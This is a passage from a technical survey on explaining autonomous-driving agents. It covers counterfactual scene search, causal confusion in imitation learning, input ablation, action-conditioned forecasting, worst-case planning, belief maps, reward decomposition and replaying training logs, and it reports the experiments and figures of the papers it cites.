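Instead of trying out deletions, a program can search for a change that reverses the decision. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022) do this in *STEEX* with an image generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture. The search starts from the numbers $z_0$ that reproduce the original image and adjusts them to minimise

$$\ell\big(M(G(z)),\,y'\big) + \lambda\,\lVert z - z_0\rVert^2 .$$

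$M$ is the driving network under test and $y'$ is the opposite decision, such as "go" instead of "stop". The first term is small when the network decides $y'$, and the second is small when the new image is close to the original. The designer chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two.

STEEX keeps the outline and class of every region and changes only its appearance. It can turn a red light green or switch off another car's brake lights, but it cannot move a pedestrian away from the kerb. A user can limit the search to certain regions, such as the traffic lights, to test whether changing them is enough to reverse the decision.

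*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that represents the scene as separate objects, so the search can also move them. At the crossing, the search might show that the network's output changes to "go" once the pedestrian stands a metre further back. An engineer would then know that her distance affects the decision, which deleting her would not show. Both methods find one change that reverses the decision, but other changes may reverse it too.

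Researchers applied both methods to street images from BDD100K, using networks that make predictions from single images. The results depend on the generator as well as on the network under test. Suppose the network's probability of stopping is 0.9 for the original photograph, 0.7 for the generator's unaltered copy and 0.3 for a copy with the light changed to green. A third of the fall from 0.9 to 0.3 then comes from copying the photograph. Comparing the altered image with the unaltered copy removes this part of the error.

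The search accepts any change that alters the decision, including one too faint for a person to notice. Restricting the search to images the generator can produce makes such faint changes less likely but does not rule them out. The generator may also change several things at once. For instance, it may add brake lights when it turns a traffic light red, because the two often appear together in its training images. An engineer can check the explanation by making the same change in a simulator and running the network on the result.

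Searching on a copy of the policy adds another source of error. *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) searches for small changes to nearby road users using a tree-based copy of a rule-based expert. Unless the changes it finds are tested on the original expert, they show only how the copy behaves.

### Braking because the car was already braking

An imitator can learn to use an effect of braking as a cue to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that also shows the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the imitator can learn to brake when the light is on. It will then do well on recorded data but fail to brake for a pedestrian when it drives, because the light comes on only after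 the car starts braking. An imitator that cannot see the dashboard may drive better, despite having less information, because it has to learn from the road.

Earlier camera frames and past speeds can mislead an imitator in the same way, so that it learns to repeat the expert's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem.

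Copying the previous action scores well because the action rarely changes from one frame to the next. In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each. A network that always repeats the previous action is wrong only on the ten frames where braking starts or ends, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. In a closed-loop test, however, it would never start to brake. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a related inertia problem, in which a car that has stopped fails to set off again because stationary cars in the recordings usually stay stationary.

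A copycat policy can also mislead a researcher who removes objects. Suppose the car is already braking when the researcher deletes a pedestrian from the latest frame. The policy keeps braking because the earlier frames show the car slowing down. The pedestrian appears not to matter, and the researcher still does not know what the policy is responding to.

To measure how much the history and the pedestrian each affect braking, the researcher has to vary the history separately from the scene. With the pedestrian present, the braking output might be 0.9 after a history of braking and 0.1 after a history of steady speed. Without her, the outputs might be 0.8 and 0. Changing the history would then change the output by 0.8, while removing the pedestrian would change it by only 0.1.

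De Haan and colleagues use a similar experiment to repair the policy. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every subset. They choose among these policies by asking an expert what to do in selected situations, or by running the policies and measuring the reward. Wen and colleagues instead train the imitator's features against a second network, which is trained to recover the previous action from them. Both teams tested their methods on simulated control tasks, and de Haan and colleagues also used Atari games, so their results do not show how often driving policies have the fault.

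### Switching off a planner's inputs

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran a series of such experiments on a driving agent in CARLA. Their planner receives bird's-eye features computed from cameras and lidar. It also receives separate inputs directly from the simulator for the route, the traffic lights, nearby obstacles and the car's speed. Li and colleagues set each input to zero in turn and measured how well the agent drove in closed loop.

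| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26 |
| Lane-level route | 20.64 | 29.03 |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60 |
| Bird's-eye features | 51.66 | 80.82 |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36 |
| Past speed | 93.92 | 99.59 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 | 98.43 |
| Navigation command | 96.61 | 99.11 |

Zeroing the map or the stop signs also made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the map, command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for the final plan. The result supports a narrower conclusion about obstacles, because the bird's-eye features also show where other road users are, so the planner can avoid them without the obstacle list. The paper's gradient measurements show that the plan becomes more sensitive to the list when something blocks the road. Researchers would have to remove obstacles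 from both inputs at once to measure how much the planner depends on knowing about them.

The small effect of past speed does not rule out a copycat, because the bird's-eye features include a memory of earlier frames, from which the planner could still infer how the car had been moving. The score also rose by 1.3 points without the navigation command. Li and colleagues give no spread for these scores, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

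They also gave the planner false inputs. When they changed a green light to red, the car slowed down and stopped before the line. When they held the speed input at 0, the planner produced closely spaced points and the car crept forward as if it were just starting. When they held it at 10 metres per second, the car accelerated but still steered around obstacles. The planned speed therefore depends partly on the current speed given to the planner. This resembles the inertia problem, although the car did not stay still.

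The experiments with the route show that removing an input and altering it can give quite different results. Zeroing either the route or the target point ruined the driving. But when Li and colleagues replaced only one of them with a false value, the car's behaviour hardly changed. When they falsified both inputs, the car followed the false directions, even if this meant driving the wrong way. Perhaps the planner combines the two inputs and treats a zero as a strange location instead of as missing information. Randomly masking some inputs during training should make zeros less strange, but it may not prevent this problem entirely.

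Li and colleagues report scores for the zeroed inputs but only describe the effects of the false values. The false values are closer, though, to questions a passenger would ask, such as whether the car would have stopped if the light had been red.

### Replacing the action in a forecast

Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo measured how strongly forecasts depend on the proposed action. They trained three versions of a network that predicts the next segmentation of a street scene from the last four, $S_{t-3\Delta}$ to $S_t$. Two versions also receive the car's past actions and its coming action $\bar a_{t+\Delta}$, which is the average speed and turning rate over the next step.

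One version, which they call "concat", copies these numbers to every position of the image as extra input layers, as Semantic Predictive Control does with features. The version called FiLM uses the action inside every block of the network instead. A small network turns the action into a code $e$, which rescales and shifts each layer of features $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h\,\big(1+\gamma(e)\big) + \beta(e).$$

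The third version receives no action. All three predict about 0.2 seconds ahead, then feed the prediction back in twice to reach the mid-term forecast at about 0.6 seconds.

After training, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo kept the past frames and past actions fixed and replaced the coming action with a false one. The false action was the action from a different drive, the true speed without turning, a complete stop, or the average action in the training data. They scored the forecasts by mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels the forecast labels correctly by the number that either the forecast or the true picture assigns to the class, then averages over the classes. Thin poles as a class therefore count as much as the road, unlike in the pixel accuracy that Cao and colleagues used for Semantic Predictive Control and its successor.

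#### A synthetic check

They first tried the replacements in an artificial environment where the action was certain to matter. A virtual camera points at a labelled panorama with moving cars and pedestrians. Turning pans the view and speed zooms it. In 70 per cent of the samples, the next action differs from the previous one, so the past frames alone do not determine the next view.

Adding the true action as input raised the mid-term score from 60.0 to 86.4 with concat and 88.0 with FiLM. Replacing it with an action from a different sample lowered these scores by 30.0 and 31.6 points. As a control, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo trained another FiLM network with shuffled actions, so that it had to learn to ignore them. It scored 60.4, and no replacement action changed its score by more than 0.02 points. The test can therefore distinguish a network that uses its action input from one that receives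 it but ignores it.

#### Two collections of recorded driving

The real-driving experiments used Cityscapes, where the car's own instruments recorded its motion, and BDD100K, where the motion was estimated from GPS. The table gives the mid-term score with the true action and the change after each replacement. None of the replacements affects the network that isn't given an action.

| Data and forecaster | True action | Different drive | No turning | Stop | Average action |
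|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, no action | 57.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cityscapes, concat | 59.14 | −14.78 | −7.09 | −11.92 | −9.94 |
| Cityscapes, FiLM | 59.47 | −23.17 | −8.46 | −17.03 | −17.08 |
| BDD100K, no action | 45.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BDD100K, concat | 45.15 | −4.50 | −0.19 | −2.64 | −4.49 |
| BDD100K, FiLM | 45.61 | −7.02 | −0.41 | −4.88 | −6.49 |

On Cityscapes, the true action raised the score only from 57.0 to 59.5. A false action from a different drive cut it to 36.3, below the 40.8 obtained by repeating the last segmentation.

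The past frames already show most of what the car is about to do, so the gain of 2.5 points does not measure how much the forecast depends on the action. Suppose a roadside pole has been moving 12 pixels per step and the car keeps its speed. A network that extends the past motion predicts another 12 pixels, and so does a network that calculates the movement from the action. The two are equally accurate on this recorded driving, even though the second depends completely on the action. If a researcher then replaces the recorded action with a slower one that implies 4 pixels, the first network still predicts 12 while the second predicts 4.

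Giving the network the car's action improves accuracy mainly when the car changes its motion, and an object's exact position matters most when the object is thin. On Cityscapes, FiLM's largest gains over the network without the action were 10.1 points for poles, 7.6 for traffic lights and 7.1 for traffic signs.

A large drop in score after a replacement isn't necessarily a fault, either. The network that moved the pole 4 pixels may have correctly forecast the view from a slower car, but its forecast scores badly because the recording contains only the view from the real car. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo therefore claim only to measure how strongly the forecast depends on the action, not whether that dependence is correct. The stop command offers a partial check, since a stationary car should see a nearly unchanged scene. On Cityscapes, this command lowered FiLM's score to 42.4, close to the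 score for repeating the last segmentation. A fuller check would use a simulator to generate the view that each false action would produce.

Unfamiliar input can explain at most part of the drop in scores. Some false actions were impossible, such as a high speed immediately after a standstill, and a network may perform poorly on any input unlike its training data. But the average action and the true speed without turning stay within the range of that data, and they still lowered the Cityscapes scores by 7 to 17 points.

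All the drops were smaller on BDD100K. Its cars turned less, which helps explain why removing the turn hardly mattered there. Swapping actions between drives changed the speed by an average of 7.4 metres per second on BDD100K and 4.3 on Cityscapes, so a milder change in speed does not explain the smaller drops. When Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo tested each network on the other dataset, the FiLM network trained on Cityscapes lost 13.4 points on BDD100K, and the one trained on BDD100K lost 7.8 on Cityscapes. The dependence on the action therefore came largely from the training data. The two datasets also differ in their cameras, environments, frame rates and motion sensors, and the experiments do not show which difference was responsible.

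#### An agent that explores

These results may not apply to Semantic Predictive Control, because it collects its own training data by trying out actions. When a car brakes or steers at random, its next action can't be predicted from past frames, so a forecaster has to use the action to predict well. Such data resembles the synthetic environment more than the recordings. This may matter especially for an agent that supplies the action as extra layers, as concat does, because concat depended on the action much less than FiLM did on recorded driving but almost equally in the synthetic environment.

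The advantage may fade as training continues. In the successor agent, exploration eventually stops, and the memory is too small to keep entries from the early driving, so all the entries eventually come from the agent's own choices. Those choices may again be easy to predict from the past frames. Researchers could test this by repeating the replacements at several stages of training. To explain braking, they should measure the change in the forecast probability of a collision as well as the change in the picture, since the successor's score uses that probability.

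### Drivers who only seem to yield

A forecast can depend strongly on the car's action and still be wrong about the action's effect. *Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction* (Tang, 2022) describes how this happens when a network learns from recordings to predict what other drivers will do, given one car's planned path. In the recordings, that car's path was partly a response to the other drivers, so a correlation between the paths does not show that the car's path influenced theirs.

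Suppose a car meets another driver at a junction 100 times. The other driver intends to yield in 60 cases and to go first in 40, and never changes her mind. The recorded car can usually tell what she intends. It accelerates in 57 of the 60 cases where she yields and in only 3 of the other 40. A network that learns from these recordings finds

$$P(\text{yield}\mid\text{accelerate}) = \frac{57}{57+3} = 0.95.$$

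If the car accelerated at every meeting, she would yield in only 60 per cent of them. A planner that used the 95 per cent figure as the effect of accelerating would therefore overestimate how often it can make her yield. Researchers in causal inference write the 60 per cent probability as $P(\text{yield}\mid do(\text{accelerate}))$, where "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of the circumstances. A planner needs this probability to compare its options.

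Tang demonstrates the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car travels at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally let the human go first. Instead, the robot accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. If the human kept a constant speed, the two cars would reach the crossing point about an eighth of a second apart.

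When Tang predicted the human's behaviour from the robot's whole future path, the predicted human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the manoeuvre in simulation, the human sometimes did not yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted. The prediction in effect assumed that the human knew the robot's plan in advance, but a real driver can react only to what the robot has already done.

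Trajectron++, which forecasts real traffic, had a related fault. Tang tested it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving. He divided the car's six-second plan into three two-second parts and used Shapley values to measure how much each part improved the prediction of other road users over the first two seconds. The later parts should contribute nothing, because nobody can react to them yet. The first part reduced the average position error by 0.0148 metres, but the later two also reduced it, by 0.0049 and 0.0044 metres, which was nearly 40 per cent of the total improvement.

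These amounts are only about half a centimetre each and varied widely between scenes. They do not show that the fault would cause a crash. Tang argues that its effects would appear mainly in highly interactive situations, which make up a small share of recorded traffic and so barely affect an average.

The fault came from a connection that passed a summary of the whole plan to an early stage of the prediction. Masking this connection made the network receive the plan one step at a time, and the contributions of the later parts fell to almost zero. The error of the best of six predicted paths stayed at 1.61 metres, compared with 1.73 for a version without the plan. However, the faulty version did better than the repaired one on a measure of how much probability the network assigned to the true path, so a benchmark that used only this measure would rank the faulty version higher.

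Masking the connection does not remove every misleading correlation. At the crossing, a driver may accelerate because a pedestrian has waved them on. If the forecaster cannot detect the gesture, it may learn that accelerating makes pedestrians wait, even when it reads the plan one step at a time. Random exploration in a simulator would break this link because the car would also accelerate when nobody had waved.

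### Good luck that looks like a good decision

A planner can also misuse correct forecasts. Villaflor (2024), in *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving*, examines methods that treat actions and their results as one sequence and search for the sequence with the highest reward. This kind of search does not distinguish the agent's own actions from the behaviour of other drivers, which the agent does not control.

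His simplest example has two actions. The first leads to a reward of 10 or −10 and the second to a reward of 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case, so the first earns 0 on average and the second earns 5. A search for the best single sequence still picks the first action, because it can lead to a reward of 10. The forecasts are accurate, but the search treats a chance outcome as one the planner can choose.

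At the crossing, such a planner might compare four sequences, in which the car brakes or keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits or steps out. The sequence in which the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits has the highest reward. If the agent displayed this sequence as its explanation, it would faithfully show what the planner had selected, but an engineer could easily misread it as a forecast that the pedestrian will wait.

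Villaflor tested the problem in a simulation where one car follows another. In half the runs the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and in the other half it speeds up. The following car can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 points for a crash. All the methods learned from recordings of controllers that ranged from cautious to aggressive.

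| Method | Average reward | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 58.0 | 100 |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded reward | 28.5 | 50 |
| Decision Transformer, average reward of the best controller | 68.9 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, standard search | 58.8 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7 |
| Villaflor's method | 78.5 | 100 |

Decision Transformer is a network that takes a target total reward and outputs actions likely to achieve it. When Villaflor set the target to the highest reward in the recordings, the car crashed every time the car ahead braked. A lower target prevented the crashes but made the car too slow when the car ahead sped up. Trajectory Transformer generates actions and their results together and searches for sequences with a high reward. With a more aggressive search, it sometimes crashed because it selected a sequence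 in which both cars kept going at full speed.

Villaflor's own method trains one network to generate the car's possible behaviours and another to generate the responses of the surroundings. It forecasts every combination and chooses behaviour $i$ by

$$\max_i \min_j R_{ij},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the predicted reward if the surroundings respond in way $j$. In the two-action example, the worst results are −10 and 4, so it chooses the second action. In the experiments the method considered at most 256 combinations.

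In a CARLA town that was not in the training data, the method completed 99.7 per cent of routes, compared with 97.7 for imitation and 87.0 for Trajectory Transformer. On a more varied CARLA benchmark, it had a driving score of 52.4, compared with 51.0 for Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target and 46.4 for imitation. The second comparison has no clear winner, because each method had three training runs and the standard deviations were about 6 to 12 points.

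Planning for the worst case also affects the explanation. If the car slows because the car ahead might brake hard, the forecast behind that decision may be unlikely. A display should therefore label it as the worst response the planner considered. Instance-Aware Predictive Control, the successor to Semantic Predictive Control, avoids this optimism differently. Its first scoring stage penalizes the probability of a collision, so a good possible outcome cannot hide a bad one, provided that probability is estimated well.

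### Scenes the agent could really have reached

Most of the experiments on altered scenes leave some doubt about whether the new scene could occur. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that includes methods designed to reduce this doubt. Given a state in which the agent chose one action, EARL looks for a similar state in which the agent would choose another. The library provides four search methods with a common interface, so a researcher can run them on the same policy and compare the results.

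One of them, GANterfactual-RL, trains a generator on recorded states, much as image methods do. The other three are versions of RACCER, a method that changes the agent's actions in a simulator and examines the states that follow. RACCER favors states that take few actions to reach, lie on a path the policy is likely to follow, and would be reached reliably despite chance events. The Advance version searches forward from the present, while Rewind returns to an earlier moment and tries different actions from there. For a car that braked at the crossing, Rewind might show that it would now be keeping its speed if it had slowed down two seconds earlier.

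Gajcin and colleagues tested the library on a simulated bicycle-sharing system with five stations, where the agent decides how many bicycles to move between them. They selected 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most. Each method found an alternative state for 99 per cent of them.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states (%) | Features changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82 | 69 |
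| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 100 | 31 |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100 | 57 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100 | 59 |

A state counted as plausible if it satisfied three rules, one of which was that no station held more bicycles than it had room for. Of the generator's states, 18 per cent broke at least one rule. RACCER's states always satisfied the rules because they came from the simulator. In driving, its states would be only as realistic as the simulated road users.

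The generator needed around 16 hours of training, whereas the RACCER methods needed none. Even the fastest RACCER method took 35 seconds per explanation, so these methods would suit an investigation after a drive better than answering a passenger's questions during it. They also require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so they cannot work from a recording alone.

Such a comparison explains less when many features change at once. The bicycle system has 38 features, and an average alternative from Rewind differs from the original in about 22 of them. If a similar search for the car changed its speed, its position and the behaviour of three other vehicles, an engineer would know that the policy acts differently in the new situation but not which change was responsible. The engineer could restore the changes one at a time to find out, although some of the resulting scenes might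 again be impossible. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help anyone understand an agent, leaving user studies to future work.

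## What value estimates and training records reveal about expected outcomes

Removing a pedestrian from the scene can show that she made the car brake, but not what the agent expected to happen if it had kept driving. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have only a value function, which estimates total future reward, and make no forecast of what would have happened.

Suppose that braking at the crossing always gives a reward of −1, for the lost time. Driving on gives −10 if the pedestrian steps out, which has a probability of 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Both actions then have a value of −1, and an engineer can't tell from these values that braking means a certain delay and driving on means a possible collision.

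### Why the values alone are not enough

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcomes from its values after training. Intended outcomes are the future states the agent expects its action to lead to. The proof concerns a method that has the finished values, with states represented only as rows in a table, but no simulator, record of training or model of where each action leads.

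Two agents can have identical value tables but face different outcomes. The first agent is the one at the crossing. The second is on an empty, icy road, where braking has a 10 per cent chance of causing a skid, with a reward of −10, and driving on takes the car over a rough patch, with a certain reward of −1. Both agents have learned their values correctly, and both tables contain −1 for braking and −1 for driving on. The method receives the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same explanation. An explanation that driving on risks an accident is right for the first agent but wrong for the second, and any other explanation is also wrong for at least one of them.

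In the published NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one referee objected that a single counterexample shows only that an agent's expected outcomes cannot always be recovered from its value estimates. The counterexample does rule out a method that works for every agent, but recovery is still possible for some. If a collision were the only event with a reward, and that reward were −10 with no discounting, a value of −1 would imply a 10 per cent chance of a collision. Driving rewards usually combine progress, comfort and several kinds of accident, so many different futures can have the same value.

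### Recording expected states during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Beside each value $Q(s,a)$, they store a belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ with one entry for every combination of state and action. The entry is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to reach that combination. After every step, the map changes by the same rule as the value:

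$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 elsewhere, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are the same as in the value update.

If we ignore discounting, the map for the action "drive on" at the crossing has 0.1 in its entry for a collision, and the action's value is −1. If the car drives on and hits the pedestrian, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the entry rises to $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$ and the value falls to $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1.9$. Multiplying the new entry by the collision reward of −10 also gives −1.9.

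If each state and action has a fixed reward, the two always agree, and the proof is by induction. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the table of rewards. Both $Q$ and $\mathbf{H}$ start at zero, so $\mathbf{H}\cdot\mathbf{R} = Q$ at the beginning. If the equality holds before an update, multiplying the update for $\mathbf{H}$ by $\mathbf{R}$ turns $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ into the reward $r$ and each map into its value. This gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so the equality also holds afterwards. In blackjack, the same decision can win or lose, so the researchers needed a substitute reward table to recover the values.

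A map can agree with the value and still be wrong. For example, a false map that gave a 5 per cent chance of an event with a penalty of 20 would also produce −1. The recorded map is informative because it is built from the same experiences as the value, in the same order.

*Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’* describes a simulated taxi agent that valued driving south at 14.9908 and driving west at 14.9858. These values are practically equal, but subtracting one action's belief map from the other's revealed different expected routes. The agent used neural networks, for which the proof that belief maps agree with value estimates no longer holds, and its maps were noticeably fuzzier than those of an agent that used a table.

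The maps are also large. The taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, so a table of 3,000 values needs up to 9 million map entries. For a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the network that computed the maps had about 4 million weights and the network that computed the values had about 67,000, not counting biases. A driving agent that uses camera images would have far too many states for a complete map.

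Yau and colleagues' method requires retraining the agent if nobody recorded the belief maps during the original training. The referee who objected to the single counterexample also asked why an engineer should not just run the finished policy in a simulator and record where it goes. The two methods can give different answers when training conditions differ from those on the road. If pedestrians stepped out in 10 per cent of training episodes but do so in only 2 per cent of cases on the road, the belief map shows 10 per cent and a realistic simulation shows 2 per cent. The belief map then explains why the agent is so cautious. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer criticised *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) for leaving this assumed mismatch unclear and asked for experiments showing that it occurs in practice.

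"Intended" is also a stronger word than belief maps justify, because the maps include both intended outcomes and side effects without distinguishing them. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that other action just as good. Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian, expecting that she will be safe and that it will be delayed. Driving on would be at least as good as braking if it were guaranteed to leave her unhurt, so her safety is intended. Guaranteeing the same delay would not make driving on more attractive, so the delay is a side effect.

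### Splitting the value by kind of reward

An agent can avoid the huge map by learning a separate value for each kind of reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car in a racing game that swerves either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Unlike a single value, separate values for progress and crashes can distinguish these reasons. At the crossing, braking has a value of −1 for delay and 0 for collisions, while driving on has 0 for delay and −1 for collisions.

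The parts are easy to learn incorrectly. In an earlier method called HRA, each part assumes that the next action will be the best one for its own kind of reward. The part for progress may then assume that the car will drive on, while the part for collisions assumes that it will brake. Their sum describes a car that does both. The method that Juozapaitis and colleagues adopt, drQ, first finds the action with the highest total value and updates every part for that action:

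$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big(r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)\big).$$

When the agent stores its values in a table, each part of the value estimate provably converges to the correct value for the best policy. In a small grid world, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The parts of its value estimate showed that it did this because it expected that waiting to take the treasure would bring it gold from elsewhere as well as the treasure.

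When there are many kinds of reward, the full list of differences can overwhelm a reader, so the researchers also compute the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose braking scores 3 higher than driving on for collisions and 1 higher for comfort, but 2 lower for delay and 0.5 lower for fuel. The disadvantages total 2.5, so the collision advantage alone is enough to justify braking.

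The agent chooses actions by the sum of these parts of its value estimate, so they faithfully show how it compares actions. In a simulated moon landing, they showed that the agent's choices near the ground depended mainly on extra rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad, which its designers had added to speed up learning. The penalty for crashing had little effect. A driving engineer could use the same method to discover that a car slows at crossings mostly because of a reward for comfort.

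The agent must learn the separate parts of the value during training, in an environment that provides each kind of reward separately, so an existing agent with a single value needs retraining. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a value function together. These include soft actor-critic, the algorithm used to train the driving agent with decoded maps. Even after the split, a collision value of −1 could mean either a 10 per cent chance of a serious crash or a light bump that is certain to happen.

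### Splitting the value by time

The value can also be split by when the agent expects each reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split by time step, they become

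$$\text{up: } (0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,3.26), \qquad \text{down: } (0,\,0.95,\,0.90,\,0.86,\,0.81).$$

The two routes have the same total before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. An engineer can add up such a list to get the value but cannot recover the list from the value, the same obstacle that Yau and colleagues found.

To produce the list, Towers and colleagues give the network one output for each of the next $N$ rewards and one more for everything later. They train each output on the one before it in the list, taken at the next time step, because a reward expected four steps from now will then be three steps away. The agent adds up the outputs to choose an action, so the list is part of its decision.

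To get the list, Towers and colleagues had to train new agents. They started from published agents for three Atari games and trained the new ones to imitate them, using a million stored steps followed by 4 million steps of play. Each run took around seven hours on one graphics processor. Training ran about 10 per cent slower than for the original design, at 248 steps per second against 274. The new agents scored slightly higher than the originals, for example 399.0 against 386.9 in Breakout. But similar scores do not guarantee the same actions, and the explanation describes the new agent rather than the original. Engineers who retrained a driving policy this way to explain a past crash would first have to check that the new policy also crashes in that situation.

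Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent as it is and train separate predictors for it. For an outcome $o$, such as running out of fuel, a predictor learns the discounted total $Q_{o,h}$ over each horizon up to $h$ steps ahead. The difference between neighbouring horizons gives the expected outcome at exactly that step:

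$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{Q_{o,h}(s,a) - Q_{o,h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^h}.$$

If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h$ is the probability of the event at step $h$. The predictors learn from exploratory driving, so they also cover actions that the policy would not choose. The predictors do not contradict the impossibility proof, because they use new experience from the environment as well as the policy.

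Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi with limited fuel, which has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of collecting the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and delivering them at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel first and collect the passenger at step 18 or later. In another state, they gave a probability of about 0.5 that the policy's preferred move would lead to the taxi running out of fuel at step 6, a risk that a single value would not show.

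The researchers call the predictions accurate after comparing them with exact probabilities. The mean squared error was less than 0.001 for every event, but the largest errors are less reassuring. For running out of fuel, the prediction was off by up to 0.17 for actions the policy chose and up to 0.34 for actions it rejected, averaged over ten runs. Rare failures barely affect a mean, but a crash investigator would want to know about them.

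An explanation with a finite horizon also leaves out part of the value. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the missing part can be as large as $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ for a horizon of $H$ steps. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a three-second explanation could leave out as much as 74, when the largest possible value is 100.

Unlike a belief map, the predictors describe what the policy's actions lead to in the environment where the predictors were trained. If the agent overestimates how often pedestrians step out, the error will affect its values but not the predictors. An engineer can use the predictors directly to predict what will happen, but explaining why the agent prefers to brake also requires knowing what the agent learned during training.

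### Retraining without one kind of behaviour

Some methods trace a decision to past experience instead of future outcomes. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, do this for agents that balance several objectives, such as a robot's speed and energy use. They run the trained agent for 25 episodes, cut the recordings into 20-step pieces and group similar pieces. They then train one new policy on all the groups and further policies with one group left out of each. If leaving out a group raises the reward for one objective and lowers it for another, the behaviour in that group matters to the balance between them.

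Rajapakse and colleagues use a car that brakes suddenly to introduce the problem, but they tested TREX on simulated walking and swimming robots. For a driving policy, the method might show that a copy trained without examples of hard braking drives faster and crashes more. The original agent would not need retraining, but the result would describe the copies rather than the original. The recordings also come from the finished agent, so they cannot show which events taught it to brake.

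### Replaying the training of a driving agent

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces a driving agent's decisions to events in its training. The agent drives in the CARLA simulator and uses a table instead of a neural network. The table stores a value for each combination of situation and action, with each situation described by seven coarse features, including the agent's speed, its position in the lane and its distance to an object. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chooses one of nine actions, each combining left, straight or right steering with throttle, coasting or braking.

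The full task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The agent earns reward for progress and 50 points for reaching the goal. It loses 100 points for leaving the road and 1 point for each minor hazard, such as touching the lane edge or failing to yield. It trained in six stages, starting on a straight road and ending with the full task, and learned partly from a rule-based teacher.

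During training, the researchers logged every update to the table, including the situation, action, reward, next situation and learning rate. They call an update a bad experience if it involved a collision, a road departure or one of the minor hazards. They then replayed the log in its original order from the same starting table. A full replay reproduces the trained agent exactly. In a second replay they skipped all the bad experiences from a stage, and in a third they kept them but removed their penalties, which they call neutralising.

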